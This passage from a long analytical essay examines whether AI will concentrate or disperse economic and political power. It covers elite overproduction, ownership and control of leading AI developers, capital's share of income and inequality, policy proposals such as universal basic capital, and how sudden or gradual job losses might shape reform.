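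Independent research supports part of the theory. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2014) used surveys from many countries and found that educated people were more likely to protest if they earned less than their schooling would predict. In 2010, Turchin forecast that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe, and riots and protests did increase. But that doesn't confirm his explanation, since the aftermath of the 2008 crisis and the spread of social media could also have caused the increase.

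His examples of revolutionary lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, are also weak evidence, because a proper test would count the times and places with too many lawyers and no revolution. The economist Richard Freeman's *The Overeducated American* (1976) warned of a glut of graduates. The pay advantage of a degree rose sharply over the following decades, and the disappointed graduates of the 1970s led no revolution.

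The sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose research on revolutions Turchin builds on, later wrote that he had underestimated the role of ideology in starting revolutions. To revolt, people also need a shared story about who has wronged them and what should replace the present order. Turchin accepts that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is falling, but he doesn't consider the size of this group the most important cause of unrest.

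His forecast hasn't held for the legal profession so far. The National Association for Law Placement reported that a record share of 2024 law graduates, more than 93% of those whose employment status was known, had found work. The payroll evidence on young workers is closer to what he described, because people who can't get a first professional job are the disappointed aspirants in his theory.

Turchin's forecast and Karp's are also in tension. If manual workers prospered while professionals declined, the professionals would have grievances but few followers. The danger Turchin describes is greatest if AI hurts both groups, as it might if unemployed professionals stopped buying other people's services.

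### Wider power or their old positions back?

Turchin's theory explains where leaders of revolts come from, but not what they do with power. Among his examples, Lenin and Castro set up one-party states, while Gandhi helped lead a movement that won the vote for every adult in India.

Gandhi and Nelson Mandela, both lawyers, faced rules that also excluded millions of other people, so neither could win full rights for himself without changing those rules for everyone. Professionals who lost their jobs to AI could instead ask for their old positions back, for example through a law reserving certain work for licensed people.

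Some professions have already resisted competition from AI. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, dropped a plan to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court after state bar officials warned that he could be prosecuted. Rules on who may give legal advice can protect clients from bad advice, but they also protect lawyers' fees and make legal help more expensive for poorer people. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI that year after a 148-day strike, but their contract gave other workers no new rights.

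The historian Konrad Jarausch argued in *The Unfree Professions* (1990) that overcrowding and falling incomes in interwar Germany made many lawyers, teachers and engineers receptive to Nazi promises to restore their standing. In April 1933, as it dismantled German democracy, the Nazi government barred many Jewish lawyers from practising and many Jewish doctors from treating patients with public insurance, which gave their competitors more work.

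Professionals have also dropped their allies after winning what they wanted. Working-class protest helped bring about Britain's Reform Act of 1832, but the middle-class men who gained the vote mostly didn't support the Chartists' later demand to extend it to all men.

Displaced professionals would have more reason to want power shared more widely if they couldn't get their own positions back. A licensing law can save a lawyer's job only while clients can't easily use AI themselves or send the work abroad. Once that protection failed, an unemployed lawyer and an unemployed clerk would both need public jobs, a basic income or a share of AI's profits. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Unemployed professionals and manual workers could both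 support that, but experienced professionals who still have secure, well-paid jobs have much less reason to.

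## Do AI's profits go to established firms and owners or to newcomers?

When AI does work that people used to do, the money saved can go to the firm that cut the jobs, its customers, the company that sold the AI or that company's suppliers. Who gets the money bears on two premises of the flattening argument, that incumbents' assets will lose value and that cheap tools will spread to everyone. New companies have reached the top of the AI industry very quickly, and their rise has also enriched companies that were already very large.

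### Two newcomers and their suppliers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab, and some of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion in June 2026. That put it ahead of OpenAI, which Ruwitch (2026) says was worth $852 billion in March. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which Amazon and Google each took more than 20 years to reach.

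Anthropic hasn't yet made much profit from this growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and the company lost $567 million on its operations after making $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed this loss on the high price of renting computers at short notice. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that lenders can convert into shares.

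Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Spread evenly from October 2026, that would be about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so sales would have to grow by more than half just to cover these payments. Many customers pay for what they use and have no long-term contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments not included in the total.

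Much of the money will go to established companies. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg (2026)) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however little of their computing it uses. It also pays SpaceX, which develops rival AI models, $1.25 billion a month (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo (2026)) describes notes from the chipmaker Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion would grow to about $1.5 billion in five years.

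Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through established companies. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The three companies keep a fee, can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms, and sell AI models of their own.

Anthropic and its computing suppliers depend on each other. Anthropic rents from several competing suppliers and is building its own data centres, while a supplier that lost Anthropic's business would have to find another customer for a huge amount of computing. But newcomers like Anthropic have needed rich backers from the start, much as the outsiders who got rich in 1990s Russia needed friends in government.

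### Who owns and who controls the leading developers

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. OpenAI's ownership is less clear. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts Microsoft's stake at 27%, while Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated in March that new share sales would reduce it to about 23%. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon had built a stake of roughly 5%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind, a third leading developer.

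| Developer | Holder | Stake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | No vote |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No vote |
| Anthropic | A company set up by the seven co-founders | One special share with no claim on profits | 50.1% of shareholder votes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | 26% | Appoints the board |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 23–27% | Doesn't appoint the board |
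| OpenAI | SoftBank, a Japanese investment group | About 13% | Doesn't appoint the board |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 5% | Doesn't appoint the board |

These stakes have been very profitable. Amazon put about $18 billion into Anthropic and held shares worth $161 billion at the November price. Google put in about $33 billion and held $147 billion. The two companies together gain about $28 billion whenever Anthropic's value rises by $100 billion, so incumbents can profit even from a firm that takes their customers. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

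Owning shares in Anthropic doesn't bring control of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect most of the directors. The co-founders' company has a majority of the votes on other shareholder matters. Control of a leading AI developer has therefore passed to new people (elite turnover), but only to very few.

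OpenAI's non-profit owner, the OpenAI Foundation, could spread some of the company's gains more widely. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. That is tiny beside its holdings, but it had received its 26% stake only that October. Even much larger grants would not give the recipients any say over OpenAI.

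### Falling prices and open-weight models

No developer has kept a secure lead. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Anthropic took first place in a popular ranking a year later, and Google did so in August 2024. The leader has kept changing since. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the first and tenth models in that ranking shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year.

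Customers have gained from this competition. The same report found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Leading models remain far more expensive, though competition affects them too. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

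Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The best of these models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, so they limit what any company can charge for abilities that were new last year. They are also the strongest evidence that AI could disperse power, because a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

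When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model in January 2025, it showed how quickly an incumbent's assets can lose value. Investors worried that AI would need fewer expensive chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Six months later Nvidia was worth more than ever, as cheaper AI had increased demand for computing enough to make up for any savings on chips.

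Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware, so many people rent it from the same cloud companies. These users have more models to choose from and are somewhat less dependent on the developers, but they still rely on a computing supplier. Smaller models that run on a laptop remove that reliance, but their quality is lower.

### Which firms grow when AI gets cheap

Very few companies can afford to develop a leading model. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training one had more than doubled every year since 2016. Using AI is much cheaper, so it could in principle help small firms most.

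Before ChatGPT, large firms were quicker to adopt AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 6% of American firms used AI in 2018, but most very large ones did. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) found that companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster in both sales and employment. The growth was concentrated among firms that were already large, probably because they had more data and could spread the cost of AI over more sales.

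Those companies had to build their own systems. Today a three-person firm can pay a monthly fee for AI that no company had in 2018, so these studies may understate what small firms can now do. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, reportedly had annual revenue of about $200 million in 2023 with around 40 employees.

There is less evidence that AI has caused a general boom in new businesses. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They filed about 5.2 million in 2024. AI may be helping keep the number high, but it can't have caused the original jump. Most applicants also never hire anyone.

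The stock market had also become more concentrated. At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up roughly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, compared with about 27% at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. Several of them then gained from the AI newcomers. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's holdings in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, rose by $62.9 billion between January and September 2026. Market concentration can reverse quickly, as it did after 2000, and it reflects investors' hopes about future profits. So far, though, AI hasn't reduced the value of incumbent firms as a group.

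### When profits grow and few people own shares

Large firms could in theory become richer without making people less equal, because the effect of a falling labour share depends on who owns capital. The Gini index for income can be written as:

G = (1 − k)·C_L + k·C_K

Here k is capital's share of income. C_L and C_K measure how concentrated wages and capital income are among people with high total incomes, where 0 means everyone gets the same amount. If C_L and C_K stay fixed, a rise of 0.1 in k raises the index by a tenth of the gap between C_K and C_L. The table uses invented values of 0.35 for C_L and 0.8 for C_K. In the last column, half of all capital belongs equally to everyone, which cuts C_K to 0.4.

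| Capital's share of income | Gini index, capital unequally held | Gini index, half of capital shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Americans own capital very unequally. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest 1% of households owned about half of all shares and the poorer half owned about 1%.

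Poorer households that have wealth mostly hold it in housing, which AI would do little for. Trammell and Patel point out that housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house has no role in making chips, robots or electricity. AI would do much more for new private companies, but most people can't invest in them. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anyone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 had missed its rise to a $1.5 trillion valuation.

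In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI is already pushing income towards capital. He says spending on data centres is crowding out house-building and factories, which employ far more people for the same investment. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, rather than mass unemployment. Krugman also objects to treating capitalists as one class. A retired nurse with a small pension fund owns capital, but he says most of the extra profit goes to the extremely rich, whose financial and political dominance he calls oligarchy. He therefore considers a falling labour share more dangerous than it would be if all owners were alike.

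### Would advanced AI freeze the distribution of wealth?

People can still get rich by starting a company, as Anthropic's founders did. In December 2024, the writer L Rudolf L argued in *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* (also posted as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*) that this route could close. By "capital" he means both money and physical capital such as factories and data centres. He worries less about gaps between individuals than about existing powers becoming so effective and entrenched that society stops changing.

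Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that AI would lock in existing wealth inequality. In this scenario, AI takes over all work, including founding and running companies, so nobody can rise through talent or effort. Everyone also gets about equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return. If one person starts with $10 million, another starts with $10,000, and both fortunes grow by 30% a year, they have about $138 million and $138,000 after ten years. The second person is much better off but still has only a thousandth as much as the first and no way to catch up.

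Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to grow rather than just freeze in place, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. If a large fortune grows by 10% a year and a small one by 7%, the ratio between them quadruples in 50 years. They argue that this hasn't happened before because capital has needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that could operate the hammers would remove that limit, and capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

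Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with cheap labour. Within rich countries, inheritance would matter far more, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think a democracy would find redistribution easier in some ways, because it would no longer need high pay to encourage people to work. But owners could move their investments abroad more easily once factories didn't need skilled workers nearby. An investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would take around a decade to hold twice as much there as in a high-tax one if capital earned 5% a year, but only a year if it earned 100%.

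### The economists' objections

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. In Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he describes two ways that could happen. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital could keep growing faster than wages forever. The second requires investment to stay profitable however much capital already exists. In simplified form, people keep adding capital only while:

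R > ρ + δ

R is what another unit of capital earns in a year, ρ is the return savers demand for waiting, and δ is the fraction of the capital's value lost each year. Albrecht's main point is that rapid progress makes AI better at replacing people but also raises δ, because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. Suppose savers want 4% and a robot costs $100,000. If the robot loses a tenth of its value in a year, it has to earn $14,000 that year. If a better model halves the robot's value, the robot has to earn $54,000, and far fewer robots are worth buying.

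In that case capital's share might settle at 50%, 60% or 70%. Albrecht's objection makes permanent, unlimited divergence less likely, but a 70% share would still make the economy much less equal if the same people continued to own the capital. In the table above, a share that high raises the Gini index from 0.49 to 0.67.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital would hurt workers while they were still needed. Investors would build less, workers would have less equipment, and wages would be lower. This assumes that more capital raises wages. Extra machines could instead lower wages if land or another input were scarce, as in the earlier example of machine workers. A tax that slowed their arrival could then help workers, though it would also make the economy smaller.

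The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything alongside property laws that never change, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when most farm jobs disappeared. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he suspects that everyone else is probably doomed in the very long run if he is.

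However, unstable property rights don't necessarily favour ordinary people. When Russia's property system collapsed, those closest to the assets took most of them. Thompson's argument from farming is also much weaker if AI leaves no work that only people can do. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave such assumptions unstated, and much of this disagreement depends on how complete the automation would be.

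### Owners of the wrong capital

Even if capital as a whole does well, some owners could lose everything. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Branko Milanović argues that AI could create surplus capital just as it creates surplus workers, and that the discontented might include "former capitalists who are now pauperized".

Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, is an early example. Its shares lost almost half their value in a day in May 2023, after its chief executive said ChatGPT was slowing its growth. By late 2024 they had fallen more than 98% from their 2021 peak.

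Rich families are usually protected from the collapse of a single company because they own many different things. Suppose two investors have $1 million each. One has it all in a company like Chegg, loses 90%, and is left with $100,000. The other has $100,000 in such companies and $900,000 in shares that rise by 30%, and ends up with $1.18 million. Founders and owners of small businesses are often in the first investor's position. AI may therefore change which companies are at the top much faster than it changes which families are.

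Milanović expects most of the gains to go to two groups, a few thousand extraordinarily rich people and those with high incomes from both work and capital. Service workers whose jobs AI can't yet do would rank below them, along with a "surplus population" living on state payments. He thinks a rising share of income going to capital might not widen inequality by itself, since people in the middle might come to own more capital. But he is sure that the surplus population would increase inequality, because its members would receive far less from the state than they used to earn. He also doubts that the richest would always act together. An ambitious billionaire might lead the discontented against other billionaires, as rivals did in the last years of the Roman Republic. That could bring more turnover at the top without giving the followers any lasting power.

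### Taxes, payments and shared ownership

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for spreading AI's profits. Without any of these policies, inequality rises at first and later returns towards its old level if people remain essential for at least some tasks. If AI can do every essential task, inequality moves towards the level of inequality in capital ownership, and may exceed it for a while. The table shows the long-run effect of each policy compared with doing nothing. The direction of each effect is the same in both cases.

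| Policy | Inequality of what people own | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone an equal stake in capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax capital or computing and pay everyone equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sell permits to build computers and robots and pay everyone equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax energy or land and pay everyone equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax consumption and pay everyone equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
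| Tax the use of AI models and pay everyone equally | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The tax on AI use in the last row could work even better than a capital tax in the short run, because so few people own AI companies. But it would raise very little once AI becomes abundant. Software is easy to copy, so the scarce things would then be the computers and robots it runs on, and their owners would collect more and more of the income.

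The other policies have practical weaknesses. A basic income has to grow with capital income or it gradually becomes irrelevant. A consumption tax could fail under full automation if AI systems used much of what the economy produced. Taxes on land and energy are hard to avoid, but natural resources earn less than 5% of all income. A tax on existing machines is easier to evade than permits, which companies have to buy before building anything.

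Growiec and colleagues favour equal ownership or a basic income paid for by taxing capital. Their framework assumes that people keep saving enough for capital to grow, which Albrecht doubts. It also has no numerical predictions, so it supports the ranking of the policies better than any claim about how large a tax or an ownership stake would have to be.

An equal stake, which economists call universal basic capital, would also have to be impossible to sell, unlike Russia's privatisation vouchers. Growiec and colleagues warn that the policy would stop reducing income inequality if people could trade or accumulate their stakes.

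A share of the profits would still not give citizens a say. Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic but cannot vote for any of its directors, and a public fund could hold the same kind of shares. If the fund did have votes, its managers would hold the power, so citizens would need a reliable way to replace them.

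## Does it matter whether the disruption is sudden or gradual?

Only a government willing to overrule some of the world's richest companies could tax AI's profits or give everyone a stake in them. Ezra Klein suspects that a sudden collapse in employment could produce such a government, while in Levy Yeyati's model, fast automation does workers more lasting harm than gradual automation. Both could be right, in which case whether power disperses would depend on who designs the government's help and how long it lasts.

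### Why a visible emergency might unite people

Slow job loss is easy to overlook. Suppose everyone has 20 close friends and relatives of working age, and workers lose their jobs to AI at random. If 1% of workers are unemployed because of AI at any one time, about 18% of people know at least one of them (1 − 0.99^20). If 10% are unemployed, about 88% of people do. Real losses would cluster, so a programmer might know dozens of displaced workers while a farmer might not know any.

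People who keep their jobs may also change their votes. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall reviews evidence that recessions swing elections by far more than the number of people they directly hurt could explain. Voters seem to judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing.

A sudden shock also gives elites less time to adapt. Rich Italian families had generations to protect their estates before the plague of 1629–30, and British landowners had decades to move money out of farmland. But rulers can react quickly, as England did when it capped wages within a year of the Black Death's arrival. AI companies also have a warning that medieval landlords lacked, because they decide when to release their models and can see how customers use them.

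People hit by the same shock don't necessarily make the same demands. London reports that after the mass layoffs in eastern Germany, a left-wing populist party's share of the vote there rose from 11% to 20%. By 2024, the region's leading party was on the far right.

### Droughts and democratic openings in Africa

It is hard to tell whether recessions cause democratic change, because a failing government may cause both a recession and its own downfall. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, therefore used rainfall, which governments can't control, to study the question in 41 sub-Saharan African countries between 1980 and 2004. They compared each country with its own normal rainfall and trend, and accounted for events that affected the whole region.

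Among countries that weren't yet democracies, 10% less rain reduced income per person by about 0.95% and raised the chance of a transition to democracy the following year by 1.25 percentage points. Dividing 1.25 by 0.95 gives the main estimate, that a temporary 1% fall in income raises the chance of a transition by about 1.3 percentage points. That is an increase of more than a third over the usual chance of 3.6% a year.

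The economists' explanation follows Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that a brief crisis can push rulers into extending the vote. In countries with small farming sectors, drought had no clear effect on income or democracy, as this explanation would predict. But drought might also help protesters by sending young men to the cities, where they can organise more easily.

Barron, Miguel and Satyanath, in *Economic Shocks and Democratization in Africa* (2013), report that the result doesn't hold under several reasonable changes to the analysis. Ciccone and Ismailov, in *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization* (2021), extended the test to the world's most agricultural countries since 1945. They accounted for crop damage in very wet years too, and found that democratic transitions outlasted the bad harvests that had triggered them. This is useful support, though Ciccone also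 worked on the original study.

Even if droughts do make democracy more likely, an AI shock would differ in two ways. A drought makes the whole economy poorer for a while, whereas AI could make workers poorer while giving owners more money to spend on defending themselves. Also, if job losses from AI were permanent, unlike a drought, the threat of unrest might be permanent too. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a constant threat can lead rulers to offer payments instead of the right to vote.

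### How early winners can stop a reform halfway

Gradual change gives people time to adjust, but it also gives the first winners time to protect their gains. Joel Hellman studied this problem in the ex-communist countries of Europe and Asia. Economists had expected the losers from market reform, such as unemployed workers and pensioners, to be its main opponents. They often advised governments to shield themselves from voters until the benefits arrived.

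In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found little sign of the expected revolt. Voters did throw out reforming governments, but the governments that followed rarely reversed the reforms. By the end of 1995, the chief executive had changed more than three times on average in the countries that reformed most, compared with no more than once in those that reformed least.

The more serious obstacle to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Suppose the manager of a state company can buy oil at a controlled price of $3 a barrel and sell it abroad for $15. He welcomes free trade because it lets him earn $12 a barrel, but he has reason to oppose freeing the domestic price, which would end his profit. Hellman describes bankers, local officials and new factory owners in similar positions, who supported the early reforms but didn't want them completed.

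He divided the countries that had avoided war into four groups according to how far they had reformed.

| Extent of reform | Average rise in the Gini index, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average fall in output from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

Inequality rose most, and output fell furthest, in the countries that stopped partway through reform. Hellman concluded that governments should give the losers more say, because the losers could prevent the winners from blocking further change. Countries with wider political rights had reformed more (a correlation of 0.78), though he accepted that he couldn't tell from his figures which caused which.

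Partial reform is different from slow reform. Hellman measured how unevenly a country had progressed across nine areas, including privatisation, competition policy and the law. Russia sold its companies quickly, but its courts and company law lagged far behind, and insiders profited from the gap. This suggests that the pace of AI automation may matter less than whether tax and competition law keep up.

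Later research supports part of Hellman's account. *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev 2005) tested it on 25 countries and found that high unemployment didn't endanger reform in democracies. But the study could only test what the losers did, since winners often use private contacts that nobody records. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2010) adds a theoretical reason for spreading power. In its model, reform may be easier when more people can block a decision, because this weakens special interests that want a bad compromise. Having more such people also makes a completed reform harder to reverse.

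*The Perils of Polarization* (Frye 2002) offers a rival explanation. Growth was slowest where ex-communists and anti-communists were evenly matched, as in Bulgaria and Ukraine. Neither side could impose a coherent policy, and businesses feared that the next election would overturn the rules, so they stripped assets instead of investing. Uzbekistan did better under one dominant faction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that giving losers a say is what matters. But Frye was explaining growth, and a dictatorship's economy can grow steadily while the proceeds stay at the top.

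### Why hurried decisions favour people with a plan

Reformers in the 1990s also thought a crisis would help them. *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (Hamm, King and Stuckler 2012) describes how advisers urged governments to privatise during a brief "window of opportunity", before managers, workers or returning communists could stop them. So people who want to tax the rich and people who want to sell state companies can both hope for a crisis, but the advantage goes to whoever has a workable plan and access to the officials in charge.

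Economists still disagree about whether privatising quickly helped. Hamm and colleagues compared 30 countries and found that rapid mass privatisation reduced growth, partly because governments lost revenue they needed to build courts and regulators. Using a survey of 3,890 companies, they also found that newly private firms in countries that had used mass privatisation were less likely than state-owned ones to restructure and more likely to owe taxes. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) reports that mass privatisation increased growth across 23 countries, and attributes this to how quickly governments cut their ties to firms.

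Hurry also reduces scrutiny. In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets and bar any court from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Congress added oversight before passing a much longer law two weeks later, so legislators can resist such pressure. But they often have to rely on other people's drafts. *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen rules on derivatives. A version became law in December 2014 as part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open.

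A large company can hire lawyers to produce a bill in a week, which ordinary citizens usually can't do. It may also be the only source of the information that officials need. If unemployment rose suddenly, governments would have to ask AI companies which jobs their systems were replacing and how soon others would follow.

Emergency powers are a further danger. After terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years. Parliament then wrote milder versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Egypt's government kept an emergency law in force from 1981 to 2012. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. The emergencies may not have caused the whole difference, since countries already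 in trouble are more likely to declare one. Still, a government facing mass unemployment could use such powers to ban the protests through which people would normally demand help.

### Has the backlash against AI begun?

Hall argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but hadn't yet begun a serious backlash, which he defines as concrete demands for policies that punish the industry. AI wasn't among the 20 issues voters considered most important, and no more than 1% of people in a Fox News poll named it as the top issue. He also collected three years of state bills on AI and found that those about work mostly limited how employers could monitor staff or use software to hire and fire them. None prepared for the mass job losses that some AI executives were predicting.

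Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people clearly blame AI, though he calls the threshold arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about 1 point, so a 2-point rise could decide a close election. Those estimates come from ordinary recessions, in which output and employment fell together. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so it would have to reach 6% to meet Hall's threshold. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that rate in 2030 if AI advanced rapidly.

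The unemployment rate could be the wrong warning sign, though, because it misses much of the slowdown in office hiring. Discontent could build for years without the rate reaching Hall's threshold.

Hall calls the coming situation "jobless prosperity", in which the economy booms while many people lose their place in it. In the 1930s the financial elite had suffered heavy losses along with farmers and workers, which made the New Deal easier to pass. AI's owners, by contrast, might be richer than ever. Hall therefore thinks the United States has a short time to prepare before angry voters and frightened politicians seize on whatever policy is most readily available.

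Leicht's *AI & Jobs* explains why governments might waste that period. He expects two phases of automation. In the first, AI does some tasks better than people, but people still have to do others. Some workers lose their jobs, while demand for human work holds up elsewhere and new occupations appear. In the second, AI can run whole projects without people, in so many fields that displaced workers have no other field to move into. He guesses that about five years might separate the two.

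If Leicht is right, people who warn of mass unemployment will look foolish during the first phase, just when governments should be preparing for the second. He wants these people to say openly that AI will look like ordinary automation at first. He also wants better data on which jobs AI is replacing, and modest help such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. These steps would reduce hardship and make the later debate less likely to begin in a panic.

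The five-year gap is speculation, but together with Hellman's findings it suggests that a slow start would strengthen those with the most to lose from reform. The companies that profited in the first phase would have years to secure favourable tax rules and political allies. They could welcome each advance in automation while opposing the taxes needed to share its proceeds.

### Which policies are ready

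The United States already has one automatic policy of the kind Hall favours. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. If a state's unemployment rises far enough, a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks. But neither payment helps graduates who have never had a job, and both are designed for people who will soon find work again.

Schemes that share ownership also exist on a small scale. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the 2025 payment was $1,000. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision, so even a popular dividend isn't secure. Under a 2025 federal law, the government invests $1,000 in shares for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 5% annual return, that would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18.

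AI companies have proposed much more. In a April 2026 paper summarised by Hall, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to pay for. In October 2025 Anthropic put forward national wealth funds, taxes on computing and "Automation Adjustment Assistance". The last is modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrained workers who had lost their jobs to imports. That programme stopped accepting new applications in July 2022.

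Hall takes the proposals seriously but doubts that companies can design a settlement for people who haven't yet decided what they want. He expects displaced workers to demand more, including bans on AI in some industries, a right to refuse automation and the break-up of the largest developers. He thinks companies would do better to publish data and accept binding commitments now, such as sharing profits if unemployment passes an agreed level. The choice of measure would matter because an unemployment trigger could miss people who had stopped looking for work, while one based on the share of adults with jobs would include them.

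### AI companies' part in writing the rules

Companies are also spending heavily to influence who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta budgeted about $65 million for state races in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

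The industry is therefore divided, which could give voters an opening, as rivalry between Britain's parties did in 1867. But the two sides mainly disagree about safety rules and whether states may set them, not about how to share AI's profits.

Companies have helped shape the rules. In September 2026 leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft AI law in Congress, which *Politico* published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state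 laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

These efforts concern safety, and legislators do need some of what companies know about their systems. But an industry that has already agreed terms with the government on one subject has the contacts and drafts to do the same on taxes or job losses, while displaced workers have no equivalent organisation.

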